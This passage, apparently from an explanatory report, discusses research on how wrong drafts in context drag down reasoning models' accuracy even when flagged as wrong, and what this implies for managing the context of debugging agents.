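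Marking an error doesn't always make it harmless. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave reasoning models wrong solutions to mathematics, science and programming problems, then asked them to check these drafts and write their own solution. On ten competition problems, one wrong draft cut GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy from 51.9% to 17.5%. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 88.8% to 88.1%, and Gemini 3 Pro's stayed at 98.8%. On the other competition sets, one wrong draft lowered GPT-5's accuracy by up to about six points. Correct drafts generally raised accuracy, so the extra length can't explain the drops.

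The researchers then told the models that the draft was wrong and warned them not to copy its answer. Accuracy still fell substantially on most of the tests. In a puzzle where players combine four numbers to make 24, the models' new solutions were also closer in structure to the wrong draft than solutions written without it.

When the Nemotron models correctly judged for themselves that a draft was wrong, they recovered much of the loss and sometimes did better than with no draft. GPT-OSS-20B still did badly after making the same judgment. This comparison covers only the runs in which a model judged the draft correctly, so it probably overrepresents easier problems.

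These results also show that thinking does not always protect a model from errors in its context. Qwen3 models with thinking turned on were immune to wrong totals in the running-sum task, yet one wrong draft lowered Qwen3-32B's accuracy on the ten competition problems from 65.0% to 41.3%. In the running-sum task, the models could ignore their old answers and start from the user's messages. On the competition problems, Cheng and colleagues asked them to study the wrong solution closely, which may have drawn them toward it. An agent that debugs its own code has to study its mistakes in a similar way.

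Removing the bad parts of a draft helped, but like the other remedies, it didn't isolate the cause. A procedure that kept only the steps judged useful raised GPT-OSS-20B's score on a set of science questions from 16.9% to 43.7%, close to the 47.0% it scored with no draft. The procedure also had the model write a new strategy first. With the same procedure, Nemotron-32B scored 92.0% on a set of competition problems, compared with 80.4% with no draft. Removing harmful text can't raise a score above what the model achieves without that text, so the new strategy, the extra computation or the useful steps must have contributed.

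Neither side has tested exactly what the other recommends. The running-sum errors were not marked as errors, and Cheng and colleagues labelled solutions as wrong without showing where the mistakes were. An error message is usually more specific. Their drafts were also full solutions written by other models, while a failed command may be a single line. A developer can't assume that a label such as "this attempt failed" will protect a weak model from a long, plausible and mistaken argument, but the same evidence gives little reason to delete a short command and its error message.

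How much context Manus gives a subagent seems to depend on the task. According to *Context Engineering for AI Agents: Part 2*, a post on Phil Schmid's blog, Manus starts a subagent with a fresh context for a self-contained task such as searching documentation. It shares the full history only when the subagent needs it, such as when a debugging agent has to see earlier failed attempts.

A compromise would be to keep one line saying what the agent tried and what happened, and delete the reasoning behind the attempt. In *DeLoop*, such a line prevented repeated calls almost as well as the full record. But it might not stop an agent from trying a slightly different version of the same bad idea, which is probably the more important problem for a debugging agent.
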